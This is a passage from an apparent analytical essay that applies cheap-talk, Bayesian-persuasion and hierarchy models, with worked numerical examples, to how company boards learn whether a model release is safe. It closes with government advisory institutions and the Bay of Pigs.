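In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested both cheap talk and persuasion in the laboratory. The 2019 working-paper version describes sessions with 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

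The sender first announced a reporting rule, such as "if the ball is blue, I will say red half the time". In most sessions he then saw the ball and could secretly change the rule. The message came from the announced rule with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent, depending on the session. This probability was the sender's degree of commitment. In half of the sessions he could say anything, while in the rest he could withhold the colour but not misstate it.

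Theory predicts that stronger commitment makes senders reveal less when they cannot lie and more when they can. Senders who cannot lie disclose everything under weak commitment, through unravelling, but stronger commitment lets them hold back some good news so that silence is a weaker sign of bad news. If senders can lie, their messages carry no information under weak commitment, and stronger commitment makes some of them credible. The table gives the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a receiver who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. It is 1 if the sender reveals everything and 0 if he reveals nothing useful.

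| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender cannot lie: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Sender cannot lie: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Sender can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The observed values moved in the predicted directions. Receivers also paid more attention to the announced rule when it was more likely to apply, although they often departed from Bayes' rule. But under full commitment, whether senders could lie made a large difference when it should have made none. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to what they call commitment blindness, in which some senders behaved as if they had no commitment at all. These senders told the whole truth when they could not lie and always claimed "red" when they could.

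This gives a board reason to insist on evidence it can check, even when management has committed to a testing plan. Managers may be better at designing persuasive tests than the students were. The students had sessions of about 100 minutes to learn an unfamiliar game, whereas a company that prepares one release after another has time to learn what its directors will accept.

### Persuading a board that can investigate

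*How CEO-Friendly Should Boards With Limited Attention Be?* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2021) applies a persuasion model to boards. In the model, a chief executive wants to expand the company and benefits personally from new projects, including some that reduce the company's value. She designs a report on a project for the board. The directors can then investigate further, as thoroughly as they like, but this takes time and attention.

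The chief executive makes her report just informative enough that the directors choose not to investigate, because an investigation would take away her control over what they learn. The board never rejects a good project, but it approves some bad ones. The directors never investigate, but because they could, they get a better report than she would need merely to win approval. The auditor in the release example did not help once management expected him, because he applied the same check whatever the report contained. The directors are harder to satisfy because they can respond to a weak report by investigating further.

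Less friendly boards receive better reports. Suppose the directors in the release example personally lose 0.75 from any approval, perhaps because a bad decision would damage their careers. They then have to be 95 per cent sure that a model is safe before they approve it, so management has to design a test that clears only about 8 per cent of dangerous models. The shareholders, who share the board's original payoffs, gain 0.47 per release instead of nothing. The directors still gain nothing, because their personal losses cancel out the benefit. Gregor and Michaeli similarly argue that shareholders may want unfriendly directors, but that such directors may prefer to work elsewhere.

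Earlier research often favoured friendly boards. Gregor and Michaeli cite Adams and Ferreira (2007), among others, for the finding that a chief executive shares more with directors who sympathise with her. Those models assume that she already has the information and decides only whether to share it. When she also decides what to find out, a sympathetic board gives her less reason to find out much. Management in the same company might therefore tell a friendly board more about the tests it has run, but run fewer revealing ones.

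Gregor and Michaeli's evidence is theoretical. They note that their model fits studies in which companies invested less after regulators required more independent boards, but other explanations could also account for the drop. The model also predicts that shareholders will more often choose friendly boards when directors are busy, for example because they serve on several boards. Busy directors find it harder to investigate, so the threat of investigation is weak and the chief executive can satisfy the board with a less informative report.

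## What do restricted briefing channels do to information?

Most of what a board knows has passed through other people. An engineer who finds a fault usually tells her manager, who tells his own superior, and the directors hear about it only if everyone along the way passes it on. Management may also brief some directors and not others. Either restriction can keep directors from learning something that others in the company know, even if nobody has rigged a test or lied in a report.

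### Bad news in a chain of command

Suppose that four people stand between the engineer and the board, and that each passes on bad news with probability 0.8, whatever the others do. The news then reaches the board with probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. Each of the four is fairly reliable, yet together they lose more than half of it. If the board also has an independent channel that works half the time, the probability rises to

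$$1 - (1-0.41)\times(1-0.5) \approx 0.70.$$

This calculation assumes that the two routes fail for unrelated reasons. If the engineers describe a fault so obscurely that neither their managers nor an outside auditor recognises it, both routes fail. In the worst case, of every 100 pieces of bad news, the independent channel carries the 41 that would have reached the board anyway and only 9 others, so the board hears 50.

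To see what these channels are worth in the release example, suppose the engineers recognise every dangerous model and never raise a false alarm.

| Route to the board | Bad news that arrives | Payoff, routine release | Payoff, novel release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Chain of four | 41% | 0.66 | 0 |
| Chain and independent channel, worst overlap | 50% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Chain and independent channel, unrelated failures | 70% | 0.78 | 0.13 |
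| Every warning arrives | 100% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In the novel case, the chain alone does not change the board's decision. If the directors hear no bad news, they are only 72 per cent sure that the model is safe, so they stop it, as they would have done anyway. Hearing no bad news can justify approval only if bad news would have reached them at least 62.5 per cent of the time. A second channel can therefore be worth little until it raises the combined chance of bad news reaching the board past that level.

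### When someone in the chain wants to stop the news

People also withhold bad news on purpose. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Le Bihan and Landa, 2015) traces one line of research on this to a 1986 paper by the economist Jean Tirole. In it, a principal hires a third person to report on the agent, and a central question is whether this is worthwhile when that person and the agent may collude.

Suppose the head of safety has hard evidence that a model is dangerous, and the chief executive will get a $300,000 bonus if the company releases the model. He would give up anything short of $300,000 to keep the evidence from the board. Instead of cash, he could promise her a promotion or a larger budget. The board can outbid him by rewarding her for bad news. If a favour that costs him $300,000 is worth only $100,000 to her, a reward slightly above $100,000 is enough. The board could also cut his bonus,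 which would reduce the most he would offer. Rewards for bad news are safe only when the evidence is hard, because otherwise she could earn them by inventing faults.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) reports that Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) extended Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model to chains in which every person can alter the message. They found that if nobody chooses messages at random, intermediaries cannot improve the information and their order makes no difference.

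In the earlier budget example, management wanted $5 million more than the right amount and could credibly report a "small", "medium" or "large" need, to which the board responded with about $7 million, $30 million or $73 million. If a finance director who wants $10 million too much carries the message, he passes it on unchanged. When he hears "small", his ideal budget is about $17 million, which is closer to the board's response to "small" ($7 million) than to "medium" ($30 million). If he wants $15 million too much, his ideal is about $22 million, so he changes "small" to "medium" and the three-way report loses its credibility. Only a two-way report is then credible, and the board's expected loss rises from 0.016 to 0.023. The order of intermediaries does not matter because each one must be willing to repeat the message, wherever he stands in the chain.

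The order of people in the chain matters in Mahzoon's model, which uses Bayesian persuasion. The first person designs a report on the facts, and each later person can pass it on or make it less informative but cannot add information. Everyone commits in advance to how they will report, and people further up can see what those below them have chosen.

In a version of the novel release with two people below the board, the chief executive wants to release every model, and the head of safety wants to release a model only if it is at least 95 per cent likely to be safe. If the chief executive designs the test and the head of safety reports to the board, his test has to meet her standard, because she can blur any weaker result until the board stops every model. His test therefore clears only about 8 per cent of dangerous models, and the board's expected payoff is 0.47. If she designs the test and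 he reports to the board, he will blur any result she gives him until a cleared model is just 80 per cent likely to be safe. She prefers no releases to releases at that level, so she designs a test that reveals nothing, and the board stops every model and gets a payoff of 0.

The same two people, with the same motives, produce very different results depending on which of them speaks to the board. Mahzoon concludes that a top decision-maker gains most by choosing the last person in the reporting chain well. But a head of safety who opposed every release would be no use in that position, because no test could satisfy her.

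### A poorer source outside the chain

A principal can also get information from outside the chain. Stovepiping is when analysts pass raw information directly to decision-makers. *Stovepiping* (Gailmard and Patty, 2013) studies an agent who can censor what the principal sees and an outsider who can supply unfiltered information of lower quality. The outsider may or may not have access to the agent's information.

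Gailmard and Patty found that an agent may tell his principal more because an outside source is less well informed than he is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a model fails one test because of a fault that engineers have since largely repaired. The full report would leave the board 85 per cent sure that the model is safe. An outsider knows only that the model failed, and that news alone would leave the board 70 per cent sure. Management might prefer to say nothing, but if the directors are likely to hear the outsider's account, it does better to show them the full report. Management would not have this reason to disclose if the outsider could explain the repair equally well.

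The agent may instead "destroy" information, in Gailmard and Patty's term, so that the principal has no basis for changing policy. Management has reason to do this when a full report would damage it as much as a leak. Suppose there are 100 routine releases, and management has conclusive results for half the models and hides the five bad results. The board approves everything and gets a payoff of 0.5 per release. An outsider who can reveal half of the hidden results would raise this to 0.6. If management can delete the bad results before the outsider sees them, the payoff falls back to 0.5, and the engineers also lose the records they need to repair the models.

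Gailmard and Patty conclude that stovepiping can help or harm the principal, depending on what the principal and the outsider want and how likely the outsider is to have the agent's information. A board that opens such a channel has good reason to require engineers to keep their test records where management cannot delete them.

### Whistleblowers and the people they bypass

Whistleblowing is an independent channel that an employee opens herself. In 2008, the political scientist Michael Ting modelled how it affects her work. In the model, her effort determines the quality of a project, and her manager decides whether to approve the project and whether to discipline her. She can reveal the project's quality to a politician, who may then overrule the manager. She and the politician both want only good projects to go ahead.

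Ting found that the value of protecting whistleblowers depends on the manager. If the manager tends to reject projects, protection stops him from suppressing effort and always helps the politician. If he tends to approve them, protection may reduce effort so much that the loss outweighs the value of the extra information, and the politician may do best to ban whistleblowing. For example, suppose an engineer's manager will release whatever model she builds. If she cannot appeal to anyone else, she can prevent a dangerous release only by making the model safe. Being able to alert the board lets her rely on it to stop a bad model instead of repairing the model herself.

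Managers at a company racing to release products are more likely to resemble the second kind, so Ting's warning could apply to them. But its importance depends on how much damage a bad release would do. Suppose 95 per cent of models are safe when the engineer cannot alert the board. When she can, only 70 per cent are safe, but she reports every dangerous one. The board expects $0.95 - 0.05 \times 4 = 0.75$ without whistleblowing and 0.70 with it, so banning whistleblowing is slightly better. If the loss from a dangerous release were greater than 5, allowing whistleblowing would be better. For accidents that could do catastrophic harm, the drop in effort would have to be extreme to justify a ban.

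A protected channel may still carry few messages if managers can punish the people who use it. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyse a principal who intervenes based on a monitor's reports, when the agent can threaten to retaliate against anyone likely to have informed. If the principal intervenes only after a complaint, every intervention exposes the person who complained, which makes the agent's threat credible enough to keep her quiet. A successful policy has to make the connection between complaints and interventions less clear.

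A board could use random inspections to make it harder for managers to tell whether a whistleblower prompted an investigation. Suppose that one release in ten prompts a complaint, and the board investigates all of those and a random fifth of the others. For every 100 releases, this adds 18 random investigations to the 10 prompted by complaints. A manager who blames a whistleblower for an investigation would then be right about 36 per cent of the time.

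More whistleblowing does not always help the principal. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014) models a higher court that learns from a whistleblower when lower courts disobey it. Reports are most informative when they are rare, and beyond a certain point more of them reduce compliance. Even a whistleblower who wants exactly what the higher court wants reports too often. Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng's model, described in McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, predicts that large rewards can reduce whistleblowing by affecting communication between managers and employees.

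### The case for a chain of command

Companies discourage direct channels even though these can bring senior people much bad news that they would otherwise miss. A common explanation is that senior people have too little time to listen to everyone. In *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, Friebel and Raith (2004) propose another reason, that a chain of command protects managers who hire able subordinates.

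In one model, a principal appoints a manager, who recruits and trains a worker. If the worker is better than the manager, she can prove it with hard evidence, which reaches the principal with probability $\phi$. If it does, the principal promotes her and fires the manager. Without this evidence, the principal keeps the manager if the unit has performed well and replaces him if it has not.

Suppose that a weak manager's unit performs well 60 per cent of the time with a strong worker and 40 per cent of the time with a weak one. With a weak worker, he keeps his job with probability 0.4. With a strong worker, he keeps it only if the unit performs well and her evidence does not get through, which has probability $0.6(1-\phi)$. If hiring either worker costs the same, he prefers the strong one only when

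$$0.6(1-\phi) > 0.4, \quad\text{so}\quad \phi < \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Once the workers' direct channel to the principal works more than a third of the time, the manager protects himself by hiring someone weaker. The principal then has a better chance of hearing from talented workers but has fewer of them.

In their 2001 working paper, Friebel and Raith found that a firm may do best with no direct communication, some, or as much as possible, depending on the circumstances. They expect restrictions where hiring is hard to monitor, where good subordinates are costly to find, and where much of an employee's reward comes late in her career.

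Their evidence that managers fear being bypassed comes mostly from writing on management. They cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9 per cent had subordinates appraise their managers, and warnings that managers may punish employees who rate them badly. This fits the theory, but it does not establish that managers with open channels beneath them hire weaker people. The fear of reprisal is also a reason to protect direct channels.

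In a company that tests dangerous products, a board might try to allow direct reports about tests while discouraging complaints about managers. The two are hard to separate, because an engineer who reports a fault that her manager missed also gives the board evidence about the manager. Friebel and Raith discuss other ways to keep managers willing to hire able people, including central personnel departments, job guarantees for managers and promoting able workers into other units. These measures have drawbacks, but they would let a board hear from engineers without giving managers as much reason to avoid hiring good engineers.

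Passing on less detail can also make people in a reporting chain think harder. *Hierarchical Reporting, Aggregation, and Information Cascades* (2006) argues that when each tier sends up only its recommendation, the next tier is less certain and so more willing to add its own view. By contrast, a reviewer who receives a detailed file from a trusted colleague may approve the recommendation without adding a view. But when the detail isn't passed on, the board also loses it, unless someone keeps the file where the directors can consult it.

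Extra layers may improve oversight when their job is to check the layer below. In Le Bihan and Landa's model, a principal who cannot observe the agent's effort appoints overseers who can investigate, though doing so is burdensome. Each overseer decides whether to keep or fire the person below. A single overseer helps little, because the principal cannot tell whether he has investigated. Adding a second can make it more credible that the first will reward effort and punish the lack of it, so the agent may work harder. The benefit disappears if the overseers already know whether the project has succeeded, because they can then judge by the outcome, as the principal could have done without them, and none of them investigates. A safety review before release at least avoids that problem, since the outcome is not yet known.

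### Directors who each know part of the story

Information can also fail to come together after it has reached the board. Suppose that a routine release has produced three independent warning signs, each 1.6 times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Management tells each of three directors about a different sign, and none of them knows that the others have heard anything. After $k$ signs, the probability of safety is

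$$P(\text{safe} \mid k \text{ signs}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 1.6^k}.$$

| Warning signs a director knows | Probability of safety | Expected payoff from approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Approve |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.25 | Approve |
| 2 | 0.78 | −0.11 | Stop |
| 3 | 0.69 | −0.56 | Stop |

All three directors vote to approve, although together they have enough information to stop the release. Their unanimous vote may even reassure them. Voting adds up their decisions but not the reasons behind them, so a larger board briefed in the same way would make the same mistake. Two directors who compared notes would both change their minds. (If the three signs all came from a single fault, they would count for less, and the board might be right to approve.)

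Management may instead brief one director well and rely on her to persuade the rest. Consider again the novel release in which management sees a score between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for safe models. Management shows the score to one director, who tells her colleagues only whether she would approve. If she does so at any score of $t$ or above, her approval raises their confidence to

$$\frac{0.6(1+t)}{0.6(1+t)+0.4(1-t)}.$$

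A director who shares her colleagues' payoffs would approve a model if its score was 0.73 or higher. Her colleagues could safely follow her, and the board's expected payoff would be 0.16, the same as if everyone had seen the score. But management would rather brief a more enthusiastic director. Her colleagues will follow her as long as her approval makes them at least 80 per cent sure that the model is safe, which requires her cut-off $t$ to be at least 0.45. At that cut-off, she is willing to approve a model that she thinks is only 56 per cent likely to be safe. If management briefs her, the board approves 60 per cent of models instead of 31 per cent, and its expected payoff falls to 0.

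In this example, management gains by choosing the right messenger, even though nobody alters the evidence and the directors know how keen she is. If the directors wrongly believed that she was as careful as they were, management could choose an even keener messenger, and the directors would do worse than if they had ignored her. The directors can protect themselves by choosing who gets the briefing or by asking the messenger for the score.

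A possible advantage of selective briefing is that management may collect more information if it doesn't have to show it to everyone. Suppose the board decides on a routine release, while a separate safety committee decides how closely to monitor the model afterwards. Close monitoring reduces the harm from a dangerous model from 4 to 3. If the board had to see every result, a management set on release would run no test, and the expected payoff would be 0.5. If only the committee saw the result, management could run a conclusive test without endangering the release, and the payoff would be $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$. That is better than no test, but the board would get 0.9 by seeing the result itself, so it has no reason to accept this arrangement if it can order the test.

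### Who does the checking

Sharing all information with every director can also weaken oversight, because each may wait for another to investigate. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) models two legislative principals who oversee the same agency. Each can pay for an audit that may reveal how efficient the agency is. Both learn the result of either audit, so each has a reason to leave the expense to the other. The principals may therefore audit too little, even though both value the project and agree on what the agency should do.

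The same thing can happen on a board. Suppose two directors would each gain 0.4 from knowing the truth about a routine release. Either can inquire at a personal loss of 0.25, with a 50 per cent chance of success. One inquiry would give each director an expected gain of 0.2, and their combined gain of 0.4 would exceed the loss. But neither director inquires, because the one who did would bear the whole loss of 0.25 for a personal gain of only 0.2.

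Gailmard found that more effective audits make this problem worse and can leave the principals worse off overall. Suppose an inquiry now costs only 0.09.

| Chance that an inquiry succeeds | Gain to a director from making a second inquiry | Directors who inquire | Chance that the board learns the truth | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.096 | 2 | 84% | 0.49 |
| 70% | 0.084 | 1 | 70% | 0.47 |

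The better method makes a second inquiry less useful, because the first has probably already found the answer. One director therefore leaves the inquiring to the other, and the board becomes less likely to learn the truth.

In Gailmard's model, principals may also audit for private benefits, such as the publicity a legislator gets by attacking waste. Directors who work behind closed doors get little such publicity. Unlike rival legislative committees, however, they can agree to assign one director to check safety and provide the time and staff to do it. The board then depends heavily on that director, so it matters whether the board or the chief executive chose them.

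## What is lost when advisers are kept out?

An adviser who knows only what management knows can still help a board, because management reports differently when someone else can contradict it. A board that loses such an adviser may therefore lose more than the adviser's own information. The size of this further loss depends mainly on what the adviser wants and whether he can prove what he says.

### Rivals who hold the same evidence

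*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In its model, where the parties can prove what they say, a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may need no competition, because she assumes that anything a party withholds would hurt its case. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough, but it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

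The earlier safety grades, which run from 1 to 5, show why opposed interests matter. Suppose the directors naively take silence to mean a 3. Management shows them only the 4s and 5s. A head of safety who knows the grades and wants the board to think badly of the model shows them every 1 and 2. Only the 3s go unreported, so the directors judge every model correctly without having to consider anyone's motives. If the head of safety also wanted to impress the board, both advisers would hide the 1s and 2s, and the directors would overrate those models by taking them for 3s.

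Excluding the head of safety harms a trusting board most, because sceptical directors who knew that every model had a grade would work out the hidden grades without him.

### Why opposed advocates may search harder

Evidence usually takes work to find, and a principal often cannot see how hard an investigator has looked. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) analysed a principal who can reward investigators based only on her final decision. They found that she does better with two advocates with opposing interests than with one unbiased investigator, because the advocates either produce more information or cost less to employ.

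An invented example illustrates the reason. Suppose a board releases a model widely if it sees only favourable evidence, stops it if it sees only unfavourable evidence, and chooses a limited release if it sees both or neither. A proper search for either kind costs $12,000 in effort and succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

A neutral investigator earns a bonus if his findings move the board away from the limited release. If he searches on one side only, he earns it 40 per cent of the time. Searching on both sides raises this only to $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 48$ per cent, because two successful searches cancel each other out. The second search costs him $12,000, so the bonus must be at least $12,000 / 0.08 = $150,000 to make it worthwhile. At that bonus, the board expects to pay him $72,000 for $24,000 worth of effort. He also has a reason to hide the evidence on one side whenever he finds evidence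 on both.

Now suppose the board hires two advocates and pays each only if it decides in his favour. When both search, each wins 24 per cent of the time, so a bonus of $50,000 is enough. The board expects to pay them $24,000 in total, a third of what the neutral investigator costs. If searches succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would persuade the neutral investigator to search on both sides.

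People who disagree with the board may want more evidence even without a bonus. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* proves that if one person has a lower prior than another, he expects a more informative test to reduce the other's confidence by more, on average. Suppose the directors are 90 per cent sure that a model is safe and the head of safety is only 60 per cent sure. The test that passes 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of dangerous ones would leave the directors about 98 per cent sure after a pass and 53 per cent sure after a fail. They expect their confidence to stay at 90 per cent on average. The head of safety thinks a fail is more likely than they do, so he expects their confidence to average about 81 per cent. The theorem implies that each side expects good evidence to support its own view, which gives a sceptic a motive to ask for tests that nobody else has requested.

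### Advisers who cannot prove what they say

With cheap talk, the value of a second adviser depends on whether his bias runs in the same direction as the first's. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies two perfectly informed experts who advise a decision-maker one after the other. The second expert has no facts to add, so consulting both can help only by changing what each one says. If the experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both is always better, although the decision-maker still does not learn everything.

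In the earlier budget example, management wants to spend $5 million too much. A finance director who wants to spend $10 million too much would be no help to the board, because he would support management's exaggerations. One who wants to spend too little could object to them. A chief executive who admits only like-minded advisers can therefore give the board several opinions that together are no more informative than his own.

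Advisers who each have only part of the information raise further problems. Valsecchi describes a 1993 model by David Austen-Smith in which two biased experts each receive an imperfect signal. The decision-maker learns more if they report one after the other than if they report at the same time, and whether their biases agree makes little difference. In a 2002 model by Asher Wolinsky, many experts share preferences that differ sharply from the decision-maker's. She divides them into groups, lets them talk only within their group and takes one report from each group. Each group chooses its report as if that report will decide the outcome, and she gets more information than the experts would like to give her. Barriers between advisers can therefore help a principal, at least when the principal decides where to put them.

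### When another source cannot reduce information

Advisers can also influence a decision through the tests they commission. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) extended Bayesian persuasion to several senders and found that competition between them does not always produce more information.

In one example, two drug companies each sell a drug that works well for 20 per cent of patients, and each can reveal which patients its drug works for. Half of all patients always buy whichever drug looks better, while the rest buy only if they are more than 50 per cent sure that the drug will work for them. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If only one does, it sells to 20 per cent, because the other 80 per cent learn that its drug will not work for them. Half of those patients buy from its rival, which then sells to 40 per cent. If both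 reveal everything, each sells to 34 per cent. Both would gain from an agreement to disclose, but without one neither discloses.

The trouble disappears if each company can also test its rival's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica call the required condition Blackwell-connectedness. Let $\pi$ be any combination of tests that the senders could run, $\pi'_{-i}$ any combination of tests by everyone except sender $i$, and $\langle \cdot \rangle$ the information that a set of tests provides. The condition is that whenever $\langle \pi \rangle$ is at least as informative as $\langle \pi'_{-i} \rangle$, sender $i$ has a test $\pi'_i$ for which

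$$\langle \pi'_{-i} \cup \pi'_i \rangle = \langle \pi \rangle.$$

When every sender can act alone to raise the total information to any higher level the group could reach, colluding senders never reveal more than competing ones. If they did, at least one of them would prefer the extra information to come out, and he could have released it by himself.

Adding a sender requires a stronger assumption, that all senders have access to exactly the same tests. Under both conditions, the least informative equilibrium with fewer senders cannot be more informative than the least informative one with more. (There may be other equilibria, because once two senders have revealed everything, neither can take it back alone.)

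In the novel release, an outside auditor who could catch only half of the dangerous models did not help the board, because management loosened its test to compensate. Suppose instead that a head of safety wants to release only safe models and can run any test he likes. He can examine every model that management's test clears, however loose that test is, so the board gets the full 0.6. But if he needs management's permission to use computers or staff, he no longer meets the condition, because management can block his tests. A company can therefore deprive its board of his help by restricting what he may test, even if he attends every meeting.

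Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, reach a similar result for senders with exactly opposed interests who run independent experiments. With two possible states, such as safe and dangerous, every equilibrium reveals the truth as long as at least one sender has a nontrivial preference about what is revealed.

Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that senders choose their tests at the same time, that tests cost nothing, that everyone sees the results and that no sender can obscure another's findings with useless messages. In *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, Li and Norman (2018) construct examples in which adding senders reduces information because the senders move in sequence, choose their tests at random or cannot correlate their tests freely.

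The order of speaking is the easiest of these to picture. Li and Norman (2019), in *Sequential Persuasion*, give an example with three possible actions. It fits a board that stops a model if the probability that it is safe is below one-third, releases it fully if that probability is above two-thirds, and otherwise chooses a limited release. The board starts with a probability of 0.8 that the model is safe. The head of research prefers a limited release, then a full release, then a stop. The head of sales prefers a full release, then a stop, then a limited release.

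If the head of research is the only adviser, he can design a test that proves 40 models in 100 safe. Each of the other 60 then has exactly a two-thirds chance of being safe, which leaves the board indifferent between a limited and a full release, so it gives them the limited release he wants. If the head of sales speaks after him, she could expose a few dangerous models among those 60, and the board would then give most of the others a full release. Since he can no longer get a limited release, and more testing only risks a stop, he runs no test, and the board fully releases every model without learning anything about them.

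If she speaks first, she reveals the whole truth, because any doubt she left would let him steer some models towards the limited release she dislikes. The two therefore tell the board everything or nothing, depending on who speaks first. (The board's payoff does not fall when he stops testing, because his test never gave it a reason to prefer another action.) Li and Norman proved that, in general, adding an adviser is certain not to reduce information only if the new adviser speaks first. They also found that sequential advice is never more informative than simultaneous advice when advisers choose their tests without randomising. Austen-Smith's opposite result comes from a different setting, in which experts already have private signals and cannot prove them.

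In a laboratory study, *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye (2021) found that two competing senders together publicly revealed more information than a single sender did, even though they took turns.

### What an adviser is worth to the board

In the earlier routine release example, conclusive test results exist half the time and management hides the bad ones. The board approves every model, for a payoff of 0.5, although management knows that five in every 100 are dangerous.

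If an adviser also sees the results and passes on a bad one with probability 0.8, he exposes four of the five, and the board stops them. It approves the other 96 models, of which 90 are safe and 6 dangerous, so its payoff is $0.90 - 0.06 \times 4 = 0.66$. Excluding him lowers the board's payoff by 0.16 per release.

| Probability that results exist | Approved without adviser | Payoff without adviser | Approved with adviser | Payoff with adviser |
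|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.50 | 98% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 96% | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 54% | 0.54 | 95% | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 72% | 0.72 | 94% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 90% | 0.90 |

Management can gain from the adviser too. When results exist 60 per cent of the time, a board without him stops every model that has no good result. With him present, his silence reassures the board enough that it approves most of them, so management can release 95 models in 100 instead of 54. Management would want him present before it had any results, but would prefer him absent once it had a bad one.

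An adviser who passes on only bad news is less useful for the novel release. The board stops that release unless it sees a good result, so he can't change the decision.

### What his absence reveals

Directors who usually see an adviser may notice when he is missing. Suppose that management now reports no results at all, good or bad, and excludes the adviser whenever a result is bad. He also misses some of the other meetings because of illness or travel. If he misses a fraction $a$ of those, then

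$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{absent}) = \frac{90a}{95a + 5}.$$

The 5 stands for the models with bad results, and he is always absent when those are discussed. The other 95 are the 90 safe models and the 5 dangerous ones that nobody has tested conclusively. If he misses 20 per cent of ordinary meetings, his absence lowers the probability of safety to 18/24, or 0.75, and the board stops the release. If he misses 30 per cent, the probability is about 0.81 and the board approves.

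The switch comes at about 29 per cent. An adviser with an irregular schedule is therefore easier to exclude than one who always attends. If he missed only 2 per cent of ordinary meetings, his absence would lower the probability of safety to about 0.26. A standing invitation is useful partly because it makes any exception easy to notice.

Management could also exclude him less consistently. If he misses 20 per cent of meetings for ordinary reasons, management could keep him out of 70 per cent of those that follow a bad result, and his absence would leave the board 80 per cent confident, the minimum for approval. Directors judging how much an absence means therefore have to consider how careful management has been.

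The directors can learn nothing from an adviser's absence if they do not expect him to attend. Keeping information from an adviser who attends can be even worse, because the directors may take his silence as a sign that all is well. Suppose results exist 60 per cent of the time, management again shows only the good ones, and the directors wrongly believe that the adviser sees the bad ones. If nobody reports a result, the directors are 87 per cent confident and approve, when the true probability is 78 per cent. Their payoff is 0.5, compared with 0.54 if they had no adviser and knew it.

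### How governments organise advice

Political leaders also decide which officials may advise them and whether those officials may talk to one another. In *Bureaucracies at War*, Tyler Jost (2024) asks how these choices affect whether leaders start conflicts that go badly for them. He distinguishes three kinds of advisory institution. Integrated institutions give agencies access to the leader and let them share information with each other. Siloed institutions give agencies access but limit what they share with each other. Fragmented institutions largely shut the bureaucracy out.

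Using an original cross-national data set and case studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States, Jost finds that leaders with integrated institutions are less likely to miscalculate. He attributes this partly to competition between agencies. An army that exaggerates its chances risks an objection from a foreign ministry that has seen the same reports. In a siloed system, the leader hears from both, but neither knows enough about the other's claims to challenge them.

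Leaders choose these institutions, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Jost argues that the arrangements that provide the best information also make it easier for officials to punish the leader, so leaders who feel threatened by their officials keep them apart or shut them out. Such leaders may also be more inclined to take risks abroad for reasons unrelated to advice. Statistical controls can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured. Case studies can establish what information reached a particular leader, but not directly what he would have done with better advice.

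### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Cuban forces defeated them within three days. President John F. Kennedy had approved the landing after several meetings in which the plan's main advocates were Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, and Richard Bissell, who ran the agency's covert operations.

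Secrecy kept out several people who were well placed to question the plan. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to Kennedy, wrote in *A Thousand Days* (1965) that nobody officially told Robert Amory, the head of the CIA's own analysts, about it. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, refused to let his department's intelligence chief study it. In a memorandum of 31 March, included in the State Department's published records, Rusk's deputy, Chester Bowles, urged him to oppose the landing. According to Schlesinger, Rusk filed the memorandum away.

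Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, found a similar problem inside the agency. His *Survey of the Cuban Operation* (1961) criticised the planners for gathering too little intelligence about Castro's forces and opponents, and for misjudging what they had. It also faulted the agency for never having experienced officers outside the project appraise the plan. Kirkpatrick thought such an appraisal might have led the agency to warn Kennedy that success had become doubtful.

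The analysts had knowledge that bore directly on the plan's chances. In December 1960, the US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Castro was firmly in control and that public opinion was unlikely to turn decisively against him in the months ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, advised early in 1961 that lasting success would depend on a sizeable uprising or substantial reinforcements. Amory's analysts could have told Kennedy how unlikely such an uprising was. Kennedy may not have noticed that they were missing, because Dulles spoke for the whole agency.

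They could plausibly have changed Kennedy's decision, but this is far from certain. The December estimate already existed and did not stop the plan. Kennedy also heard objections from people who had not been excluded. Senator William Fulbright spoke against the landing at a meeting on 4 April, and Schlesinger opposed it in writing. However, they argued largely that it would damage America's reputation, which was no substitute for an expert opinion that the landing would fail. Bissell later disputed how far the plan had relied on an immediate uprising. If he was right, the analysts' view would have been less decisive.

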